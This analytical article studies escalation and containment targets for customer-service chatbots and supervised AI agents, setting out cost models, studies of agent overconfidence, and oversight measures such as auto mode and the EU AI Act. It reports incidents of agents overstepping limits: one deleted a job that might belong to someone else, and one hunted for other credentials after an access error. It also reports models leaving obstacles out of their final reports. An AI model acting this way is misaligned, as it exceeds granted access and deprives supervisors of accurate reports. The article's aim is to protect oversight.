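Individual claims barely reduce the saving, even though customers lose $585,000. Leaving out fines and the lost business estimated earlier, Design B makes financial sense unless the chance of an order for full restitution is above about 19%. If the vendor's liability were capped at one year's fees, at $0.99 for each of 88,000 contained contacts, it would cover at most $87,120, or 15% of the restitution.

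On the same figures, containing a contact saves about $7 after the vendor's fee. If the company had to pay for every $650 loss, it should transfer a question to staff whenever the chance of a harmful wrong answer is above $7 ÷ $650, or about 1.1%. If it faces only individual claims, a harmful wrong answer costs it an average of 2% × $1,000 = $20, so it saves money by letting the chatbot answer until that chance reaches $7 ÷ $20, or 35%.

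The best current systems may meet the stricter standard on ordinary questions. Assessors found serious errors in 0.7% of the conversations they reviewed from T-Tech's 2026 agent. But the threshold falls as the stakes rise. If a wrong answer would cost the customer $5,000, the threshold is 0.14%, so even T-Tech's agent should pass the question to a person unless its error rate on that topic is much lower than its average.

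## When AI agents are scored on how seldom they ask for help

AI agents that do back-office work, such as writing code, processing claims or buying supplies, also have to choose between guessing and asking the staff who supervise them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. One person may oversee several agents at once, and every question from an agent interrupts that person's other work.

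A company can score its AI agents on how seldom they ask for help, much as it scores a chatbot on containment. There is little public evidence of formal targets for internal agents, but some companies already adjust how readily their software escalates. Wang and colleagues note that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change the escalation thresholds for its customer-service agents when staff are scarce.

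Supervisors also learn about problems through escalations. A target for fewer escalations reduces what they see, whether or not the agents are making fewer mistakes.

### Errors that nobody witnesses

If an agent gets a task wrong without asking for help, the task still counts as finished alone, much as a customer who gives up counts as contained.

But a customer whose problem remains unsolved usually knows it and can phone again, complain or dispute the payment, while an internal agent's error may go unnoticed unless the agent reports it. If a purchasing agent overlooks a cheaper supplier, the order still arrives and the invoice matches it. If a claims agent underpays someone, that person may not know what the policy entitled them to.

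Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, adapted from an internal incident log, of a coding agent acting when it should have asked. One user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Another time, the agent got an authentication error and began searching through files for other credentials instead of asking for access. If it had found working credentials, the supervisor might have seen only a finished task.

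Companies often have better incentives here than in customer service. When a coding agent deletes a company's database, the company bears the loss, so it has a reason to want the agent to ask for help. Insurance claims are an exception, because the insurer saves money when a claim is underpaid and nobody notices.

A supervisor can also step in without being asked, as Alibaba's staff could with its customer-service agent. That only works if the supervisor is watching, which is difficult when several agents are running at once.

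### What a penalty for asking does

Suppose an agent has a chance *q* of making an error on a task, the error would cost the company *L*, and asking a member of staff costs *c*. If staff would catch every error, the agent should ask when

*q* × *L* > *c*, or *q* > *c* ÷ *L*

Now suppose the company also deducts *k* from the agent's score for each escalation. An agent that maximises its score will ask only when

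*q* > (*c* + *k*) ÷ *L*

With a $1,000 loss and a $5 cost of asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 0.5%. A penalty worth $45 raises that threshold to 5%. If 2,000 tasks a day fall between the two thresholds, with an average error rate of 2%, the penalty has these effects:

| Daily result for the 2,000 tasks | No penalty | $45 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to staff | 2,000 | 0 |
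| Cost of staff time | $10,000 | $0 |
| Errors that staff catch | 40 | 0 |
| Loss from errors | $0 | $40,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$10,000** | **$40,000** |

The company saves $10,000 a day in staff time and loses $40,000 to errors. The saving is easy to see because, at $60 an hour, it equals about 167 hours, the daily work of 21 people. The losses may take months to appear, and the supervisor's record will show 40 fewer errors a day because staff no longer find them.

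The result depends on whether the $45 is a real cost. If an interruption also breaks a programmer's concentration and costs $50 in total, the 5% threshold is right. Asking about all 2,000 tasks would then cost $100,000 to prevent $40,000 in losses. A manager who proposes a penalty should be able to say which cost it represents. A penalty that reflects only a wish for a better score makes the agent take risks that aren't worth taking.

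### When several agents share one supervisor

The downside of asking for help depends partly on who else is waiting. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which two coding agents need the same person at the same time. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Answering one agent delays the answer to the other.

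In the derivation above, suppose five other agents are idle while the supervisor spends five minutes on a question, and each minute an agent is idle costs 10 cents. The delay adds $2.50 to the $5, so the threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.75%. This supports raising the threshold somewhat at busy times, though not to 5%.

An agent can sometimes find the answer itself. In the model that Wang and colleagues propose, a purchasing agent that lacks a specification can search earlier orders, ask the manager, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer at all. After *k* failed searches (*k* is a count here, not the penalty), the chance that the next one succeeds is

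*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* ÷ [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*]

where *p* is the chance that the answer is in the records and *α* is the chance that one search finds it if it's there. If *p* is 80% and *α* is 50%, the first search has a 40% chance of success, the second 33%, the third 25% and the fourth 17%. At some point asking becomes cheaper than searching again, and a penalty for asking would keep the agent searching past that point.

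In the model, an agent with other work to do can also be better off asking earlier, because the person can reply while the agent keeps working. If the agent then finds the answer itself, it can withdraw the question. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can work this way in Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra continues with whatever doesn't depend on the reply, makes sensible assumptions where appropriate, and waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

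Wang and colleagues tested a policy that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other by sharing the supervisor. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules for deciding when to ask. Better scheduling can therefore save a lot of supervision time without a penalty for asking. But the model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that the agent system can estimate its chances of success well, which is often untrue.

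### Whether agents respond to a stated penalty

A company could put the penalty in a rule outside the model, in the reward used to train it, or in its written instructions. A rule that blocks escalations below a 5% risk score would act much as the derivation predicts, but written instructions are less reliable.

*LHAW* (2026) tested this most directly by removing information from long tasks and varying how the prompt described the user. One version said the user was very busy and the agent should interrupt only if guessing would lead to a factual failure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more useful questions on average when the user's time seemed more valuable. But it got more of the work done when it could ask a supervisor, passing 64.9% of checkpoints, even though each question then helped less. This is roughly the trade-off in the derivation, where fewer wasted questions come with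 more unfinished or mistaken work.

Other models responded irrationally to penalties for asking for help. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models could answer a question themselves or consult an expert. Adding a score penalty for consulting made all seven do it more often, by 0.7 to 12 percentage points, even though the prompt gave them the expected score from asking.

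*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) varied the cost of a question from 1 to 10 for models controlling a robot. The best policy was to ask when the cost was below about 5.3 and act without asking when it was higher. None of the six models followed it. One asked every time at every cost level. Another asked between 11% and 89% of the time depending on the prompt's wording, but changing the cost did not affect how often it asked.

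These were question-answering and robot tests, some with small models, so the results may not apply to the best coding agents. But they show that a company can't assume that writing "each interruption costs $45" in a prompt will produce a 5% threshold, so it has to measure what the agent does. Training on a reward that includes the penalty would probably have a more consistent effect, because training changes the model until its behaviour scores well.

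### Overconfident agents

An agent that underestimates its chance of error will ask for help too seldom even if it isn't penalized for asking. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded only 22% of the time.

A penalty makes this worse. Suppose an agent's estimate is always one-third of its true chance of error. Without a penalty, it asks when it estimates a risk above 0.5%, which is a true risk above 1.5%. With the $45 penalty, it stays silent until the true risk passes 15%. On a task just below that level, the expected loss is nearly $150, and asking would have cost $5. (The ratio on routine tasks may be different, since the agents in the study were failing most of the time.)

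*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that confidence consistently exceeded success with all three methods it tested. It suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of looking for faults. Kaddour and colleagues' results fit that explanation. Estimates made before the agent started tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the most accurate probabilities.

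Confidence scores that are too high can still put tasks in a useful order. A company whose staff can review 400 tasks a day could send them the 400 with the lowest scores, even if the percentages are inaccurate. But if 1,000 tasks were risky on a bad day, a fixed limit of 400 would leave 600 of them unreviewed.

The company can also correct the percentages. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple separate model on signals from an agent's whole sequence of actions. Its estimates were more accurate than those of strong alternatives across eight benchmarks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compares an agent's confidence at each step with whether the whole task succeeds. Judging each step as right or wrong would often be meaningless because several next steps may be reasonable, and a supervisor cares more about the final result.

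### Teaching models when to ask

Developers can reward good questions instead of penalising all of them. *SpeakRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on when and what to ask, with a second language model judging the quality of each question. The trained models completed more tasks in shorter conversations. The shorter conversations were a by-product of better questions rather than the direct target, as they would be under a penalty for asking.

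*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) got similar gains without training. Its agent, REVOIR, keeps an estimate of what the user might want and works out how much an answer would improve its next action. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. It also accounts for the chance that the user will correct it after it acts, which makes guessing safer when mistakes are easy to undo.

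REVOIR scored 56% to 59% on a test of how well agents satisfied users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions scored 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. This is good evidence that an agent can ask much less and do better work. But REVOIR asked less by leaving out questions whose answers wouldn't have helped, and a count of interruptions doesn't show whether an agent left out those questions or ones that would have prevented an error.

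### How often deployed agents stop

The most detailed published figures on how people supervise AI agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code users had to approve each action by default, but they could choose to have all actions approved automatically.

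| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users checked fewer actions in advance but stepped in more often once the agent was working. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. But people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before they had much experience, so some of the difference may come from which users kept using it.

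On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that the agent can detect, to some extent, when it needs help, though Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

A target for asking less often would discourage several kinds of request. When the agent stopped, it was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, asking for approval before acting in 11%, and requesting missing passwords or access in 12%. A company could prevent many of the access requests by arranging suitable access beforehand, which would reduce interruptions without hiding anything. But a team under pressure to meet a target could also reduce interruptions by telling the agent to choose an approach itself.

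Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success makes it much more likely that the agent needed less help. Without it, the fall in interventions could also have meant that staff had stopped paying attention.

These figures come from one company and mostly from programming, where tests often reveal a mistake soon after the agent makes it. Claims handling and purchasing have fewer such checks. Anthropic's models classified the interactions, and its researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons.

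### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent that doesn't stop to ask can still tell its supervisor afterwards what went wrong. Suppose an agent preparing a monthly cost report can't open one department's file. It could estimate the missing figures and say so, and the supervisor would know to check them. If it doesn't mention the estimate, the report will look complete.

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two tests, these models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that the company added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The models otherwise scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

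No evidence connects these omissions to a penalty for interrupting people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the finding among the highlights of OpenAI's safety report but gives no cause. Training that rewards work for looking finished, or a preference for short reports, could also explain the omissions.

The finding still matters to anyone who sets a target for fewer escalations. A company might accept fewer questions during a task because it expects the agent to list any uncertainties at the end. This depends on honest final reports, so the company should check them against the agent's log of errors and failed steps. Instructions helped, which is encouraging because a company can change them much more easily than it can retrain a model.

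### Approval fatigue

The best argument for fewer requests is that people stop reading them when they get too many. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests for permission. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because careful reviewers might also approve 97% of requests if nearly all were safe.

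In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with an AI agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This changes the earlier calculation, which assumed that staff catch every error. If they catch only a share *s*, the agent should ask when

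*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*

For the 2,000 tasks between the two thresholds, asking then has these results:

| Share of errors that staff catch | Losses prevented per day | Cost of staff time | Net benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 25% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 17% | $6,800 | $10,000 | −$3,200 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $10,000 | −$8,000 |

Asking about these tasks pays only if staff catch more than a quarter of the errors. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the penalty would save the company money. (A reflexive click takes less time than a proper review, so the true break-even share would be lower.)

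Staff can also catch more errors when agents send them fewer requests. Suppose the riskiest 400 of the 2,000 tasks have an error rate of 4%, so they contain 16 of the 40 errors. Staff who review all 2,000 tasks and catch 5% of the errors will find two, while staff who review only the riskiest 400 and catch 17% of the errors there will find between two and three, in a fifth of the time.

But fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer requests wouldn't have made them good reviewers. The kind of request probably matters more than the number. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Plans give people more to disagree about, so the two rates aren't directly comparable measures of vigilance, but they suggest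 that people engage more with a question about what the agent should do than with a technical command.

Anthropic used its results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check called auto mode. The check blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so having them review every action as well would have raised the total to 943.

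These figures warrant caution because Anthropic sells the product and the testers weren't protecting their own files. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also favours auto mode, with serious unintended harm in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. But it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and users chose the mode themselves. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approvals don't make people safe, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

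Auto mode also differs from a penalty for asking because it replaces the person with another check, whereas a penalty just removes the request. It returns to manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act will also require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and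 authority.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendment didn't change the oversight duty for Annex III systems, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly gained time.

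Even then, the duty won't cover many of the agents discussed here. Annex III covers uses such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. An agent that decides benefit claims for a public agency would normally be high-risk, but one that writes ordinary business software, buys office supplies or settles car insurance claims generally wouldn't be.

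Article 14 doesn't set a minimum number of escalations or require an agent to ask questions. A provider could reduce requests for help and still comply if overseers had another effective way to notice errors. But if a benefits agent's questions were the only sign that it had misread a case, a penalty that stopped it from asking would undermine the oversight the law requires. Sending every action to an official who approves 97% of them without reading them would also be hard to defend as effective oversight.

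Companies have little detailed guidance on where to draw the line. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. The others were still in development, and the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

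## Setting targets that do not reward blocking

A company that rewards fewer escalations, from customers or from AI agents, gives its teams a reason to hide problems. It can choose a better target, but the obvious replacements have loopholes too. For example, design B, which hid the option to ask for a person, still scores better on cost per solved problem.

### Starting with the outcome

A company could set a customer service goal of solving each customer's problem within seven days, through software or a person, and connecting everyone who asks for a person to one. It would need more than one measure to track that goal.

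| Measure | What it adds | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate | Counts problems solved | Close tickets early, or count partial answers |
| Repeat contact rate | Catches failures that customers bring back | Shorten the window, or define "the same problem" narrowly |
| Satisfaction | Records how the customer felt | Survey only people who finished |
| Customer effort | Records how hard it was to get help | Ask only people who reached staff |
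| Cost per solved problem | Sets the result against the expense | Turn away the expensive problems |

Targets should put resolution ahead of containment. OpenAI reports that an earlier product from Ada, which sells AI agents, had a containment rate of 70% and a resolution rate of 30%. Ada's newer product has a similar containment rate, but its resolution rate typically reaches up to 60%, so a client judged only on containment would have had no reason to switch.

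Zendesk advises leaving partial answers and repeat contacts out of the resolved count, and warns that the resolution rate can be high even when answers are inaccurate. Closing tickets early also inflates the rate. If the software closes a ticket after a day and the customer returns on the third day, the company may record one resolved problem and one new one.

Counting repeat contacts reveals some of these failures, but the rate depends on the time window. At T-Tech, it was 21.9% over 24 hours and 39.8% over five days, according to *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. A company could therefore nearly halve its reported rate by choosing the shorter window. It could also log a chat as "missing refund" and the follow-up call as "payment query", and count them as separate problems. Matching contacts by order number prevents this.

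Satisfaction surveys miss many of the people who matter most. Only 9% to 10% of T-Tech's customers answered one. The IRS surveys chatbot users at the end of the conversation and phone callers after the call. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #3* recommends asking callers at the start whether they will take part, so that the IRS can still reach them if the line drops.

Salesforce's *How to Measure AI Success Without Losing the Human* treats steady satisfaction combined with rising repeat contacts as a warning sign. It also recommends measuring customer effort on escalated cases, which can show whether customers had to repeat themselves. Under design B, however, that survey would miss the 280 customers who gave up, because it would cover only the 120 who reached staff.

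An AI judge's ratings of the replies aren't a safe substitute for any of these. T-Tech trained one version of its agent to follow the templates behind its staff's answers. A judge calibrated against human ratings preferred that version in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. With live customers, that version had a lower containment rate than the final version (78.6% compared with 84.4%) and a higher rate of serious errors (2.8% compared with 0.9%).

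### Scoring designs A and B again

Suppose the chatbot costs $0.50 per contact and staff still cost $8. The table adds a third design, in which the company employs no staff.

| Per 1,000 contacts | Design A | Design B | No staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 70% | 88% | 100% |
| Problems solved | 870 | 708 | 600 |
| Total cost | $2,900 | $1,460 | $500 |
| Cost per solved problem | $3.33 | $2.06 | $0.83 |
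| Share of customers the chatbot failed who reached a person | 75% | 30% | 0% |
| Total cost, with $10.10 charged per unsolved problem | $4,213 | $4,409 | $4,540 |

Cost per solved problem ranks the designs in the wrong order because the hardest problems cost the most to solve. The extra problems that Design A solves cost $8.89 each, which raises its average. A manager judged on that average can always lower it by abandoning the customers who need staff.

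Charging the team's budget for each unsolved problem corrects this if the charge is above $8.89. The table uses $10.10, the earlier estimate of what an unsolved problem costs the company, which puts design A slightly ahead. Charging the full $40 that a customer loses in the earlier example would widen the gap, to $8,100 for design A and $13,140 for design B, but the company would have to be willing to count its customers' losses as its own.

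A company also needs to count the chatbot's full cost. Salesforce warns in its article, without giving figures, that automation can cost more than human service once a company includes tuning the models, maintaining the help pages and handling escalations.

### Paying for verified resolution

A bonus should depend on the number of problems solved, whether by the chatbot or a person, as judged from a random sample of conversations and later contacts. A bonus that counted only the chatbot's successes would pay the team the same under designs A and B, since both use the same chatbot.

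The sample has to be large enough that the bonus doesn't reward luck. Reviewing 200 conversations a week for a quarter would measure a resolution rate of 87% to within about 1.3 percentage points. A single week's sample could be off by almost five points.

A bonus for resolution alone could tempt the team to send everyone to staff. If staff solved 90% of all 1,000 problems, they would solve 900 for $8,000. That is 30 more than under design A, at a cost of $170 for each additional solution. Counting both staff costs and the charge for unsolved problems discourages sending everyone to staff as well as blocking.

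Companies can keep tracking containment without tying bonuses to it. It helps managers forecast staffing, and a sudden jump is a reason to read some conversations. CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* also advises keeping the measure but ranking it below resolution.

### Guaranteeing access and paying for it

A minimum standard for access to a person protects customers even when the company underestimates the cost of an unsolved problem. For example, the company could withhold the bonus unless 90% of customers who ask for a person during staffed hours speak to one within 15 minutes.

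As with a legal time limit, a company could get around that rule by hiding the option to reach a person. Suppose 330 customers ask for a person under design A and 300 reach one, or 91%. Under design B, only 130 find out how to ask, and 120 of them reach one, or 92%. Both designs satisfy the rule, and design B scores slightly higher even though 180 fewer customers reach a person.

The company therefore needs a second minimum, based on everyone the chatbot failed. If that minimum were 70%, design A would pass with 75% and design B would fail with 30%. The minimum shouldn't be 100%, because some people will prefer to try again later or drop the matter. The company should also show the option to reach a human from the first message.

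These standards will have little effect unless the company has enough staff to meet them. The chatbot fails 400 customers per 1,000 contacts, and having staff serve them all would cost $3,200. If the company based next year's budget on the 120 customers who reached staff under design B, it would set aside only $960 and make the blocking permanent.

T-Tech's trial shows why containment is a poor basis for cutting staff. The share of conversations that needed a person fell by 48%, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but staff time per customer fell by only 30.4%, presumably because the software handled the quicker cases. A company that cut its staff by half would have had too few people.

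The automation team shouldn't keep unspent escalation money, or it would have another reason to block customers from reaching a person. The company can reduce the escalation budget once an audit shows that fewer problems need a person.

### Who should do the measuring

The team that runs the chatbot shouldn't choose the sample or the definitions. Internal audit could choose both and report to the board. The finance department is a weaker choice if it has already promised investors savings from the chatbot.

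Outside checks can take little time. TIGTA, the IRS's inspector general, listened to 200 recorded calls and found that about a quarter of callers to two phone lines hadn't received quality service, according to Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. If each call lasted 15 minutes, listening to all 200 would take 50 hours.

The people who measure results also need to control the definitions. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found Social Security's published phone figures accurate, even though the agency counted many callbacks as a wait of zero. If a definition changes, the company should recalculate its past results, as Johnson and Holtzblatt recommend for the IRS in *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?*

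### Contract terms for a vendor paid by resolution

My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* notes that the industry has no standard definition of a paid outcome, so a client has to write its own. These terms could be a starting point for its lawyers.

| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Resolution fee | The client pays $0.99 × contained contacts × the share that an independent audit finds solved. |
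| Same problem | Contacts about the same order, charge or fault are one problem, whatever the channel or label. |
| Returning customers | The audit treats a problem as unsolved if the customer returns about it within seven days. |
| Requests for a person | The vendor earns no resolution fee after a customer asks for a person, even if the customer then stops replying. |
| Handover fee | The vendor earns $0.53 for a handover with full notes before a second failed attempt. |
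| Access | The vendor may not hide or delay the route to a person. |
| Records | The vendor supplies complete logs of all contacts, including those it didn't bill. |
| Changed definitions | The vendor recalculates the previous 12 months by the new method. |

The audited share pays the vendor for satisfied customers who leave without saying anything, but not for those who gave up. The bill is therefore $594 under both designs.

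The handover fee gives the vendor a reason to prefer design A. If every handover qualifies, the vendor earns an extra $159 from design A's 300 handovers but only $64 from design B's 120. The $0.53 fee is $0.99 multiplied by the 54% break-even success rate from the earlier example, so the vendor earns more on average by handing over whenever another attempt has less than a 54% chance of working.

Sher explains how Intercom's clients can find every conversation that produced a charge, but a client looking for blocked requests needs logs of the unbilled ones too. Carter (2026), in *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard*, also advises buyers to ask for results by type of request, so that success on password resets doesn't hide failures on billing disputes.

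The client can still block customers itself, whatever the vendor agrees to, which is why the internal target matters as well.

### Writing a target for supervised AI agents

For agents doing back-office work, the outcome could be "tasks completed correctly, with every unresolved doubt reported". The company can track how often agents ask for help, but it shouldn't reward a low number.

Cost per correct task, like cost per solved problem, leaves out the losses that errors cause. In the earlier example, asking staff about 2,000 tasks cost $10,000 and prevented 40 errors that would have cost $1,000 each. If the agent itself costs $1 a task, the company pays $12,000 for 2,000 correct tasks when the agent asks questions, or $6.00 each. When it doesn't ask, the company pays $2,000 for 1,960 correct tasks, or $1.02 each. Including the $40,000 in losses raises the cost without questions to $21.43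 per correct task.

Someone outside the team that runs the agents should check a random sample of finished tasks, including those where the agent asked no questions. At a 2% error rate, checking 20 tasks a day for 20 working days would find about eight errors. A team could lower its measured error rate by splitting each difficult job into many easy tasks, so the company should count whole jobs.

Agents also need a guaranteed way to reach a person. The company could require that someone answer 95% of urgent questions within ten minutes, and it should set aside enough reviewing time to meet that standard. It could also require agents to list every blocked step in their final reports. The approval-fatigue experiment showed that reviewers may miss most errors, so part of the check should test whether they catch mistakes planted on purpose.

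### Organisations that changed their targets

There is little evidence that changing a target improves service. Few organisations have published results, and none of the following cases includes a comparison of teams working to different targets.

Salesforce is the clearest case of a company that found its target was blocking people. Its support team celebrated when its AI agent, Agentforce, passed only 1% of conversations to staff. Then they read the conversations. "The agent kept trying. It was just getting in the way," the executive Bernard Slowey told VentureBeat. Salesforce made it easier to reach a person, and the handover rate rose to about 5%. Jim Roth, another executive, confirmed that 1% had been the goal and wrote that the company now focuses on "customer success, not case deflection", ITWeb reports. (Slowey elsewhere described a fall from 26% at launch to 5%, so the order of events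 isn't entirely clear.)

Salesforce's digital chief, Joe Inzerillo, said customer satisfaction rose after the change, but VentureBeat gives no figures for it. He also said the other 95% of customers had their problems solved, although the same article gives a resolution rate of 84%.

Later figures are lower. According to Carter, Salesforce said in 2026 that it had resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries. Salesforce now says it has resolved more than 63% of over five million conversations. If both are running totals, it resolved only about one in five of the conversations added between the two figures. A change in how Salesforce counts seems more likely than such a large drop in its resolution rate.

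Newer measures haven't fully replaced the containment rate. Salesforce still defines a resolution as an interaction that ends without a handover, so its count of resolutions measures containment. But it now also tracks resolutions that customers confirm, and keeps separate counts of customers who immediately ask for a person and those the automated agent failed to help.

The IRS replaced a target that rewarded answering the phone. The target's measure, "Level of Service", left out calls that went to automated responses and many in which the caller hung up. The agency beat its 85% goal in the 2025 filing season, but employees answered about 29 million of the 104 million calls it received that fiscal year, according to Johnson and Holtzblatt's figures. The National Taxpayers Union reports that staff on the main line, which counted towards the measure, sat idle while specialised calls went unanswered.

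In January 2026 the IRS switched to a rate that also includes live chats. It planned to add a broader measure by October, described as the percentage of inquiries "resolved", but an answered call would count even if it didn't resolve the taxpayer's issue. The Taxpayer Advocate Service objected that the measure must capture whether the agency resolved the issue.

Vendors' clients report better results, but the evidence is weaker. After the travel agency eSky refocused on automated resolution, its rate rose 17 points in four months, and satisfaction with its AI agent rose 19 points, according to Neal in *How to measure AI customer service success*. But eSky also gave the agent new instructions for specific situations, and ten of the 17 points came within a week of that change. The instructions probably explain more of the gain than the target does, though Neal says better measurement showed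 where to use them. Atlassian reports a 71% AI resolution rate at Leadership Circle, but that company also moved to new support software.

### When to keep a containment target

A containment target can work for simple requests if the company checks that it has solved them. The containment rate is available immediately, without surveys or a seven-day wait, and customers who only want to know where a parcel is gain nothing from speaking to staff.

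The best evidence for this approach is T-Tech's trial. The company limited serious errors, and containment rose while repeat contacts fell. The agent answered questions about a referral programme and couldn't make changes to accounts, so the result may not apply to refunds or disputed charges. The trial also lasted only eight days.

The target should have an upper limit as well as a lower one. In the earlier parcel-tracking example, containment should be about 92%. If it rises to 96% while the chatbot still solves only 90% of requests, the share of customers with unsolved requests who give up has risen from one in five to three in five.
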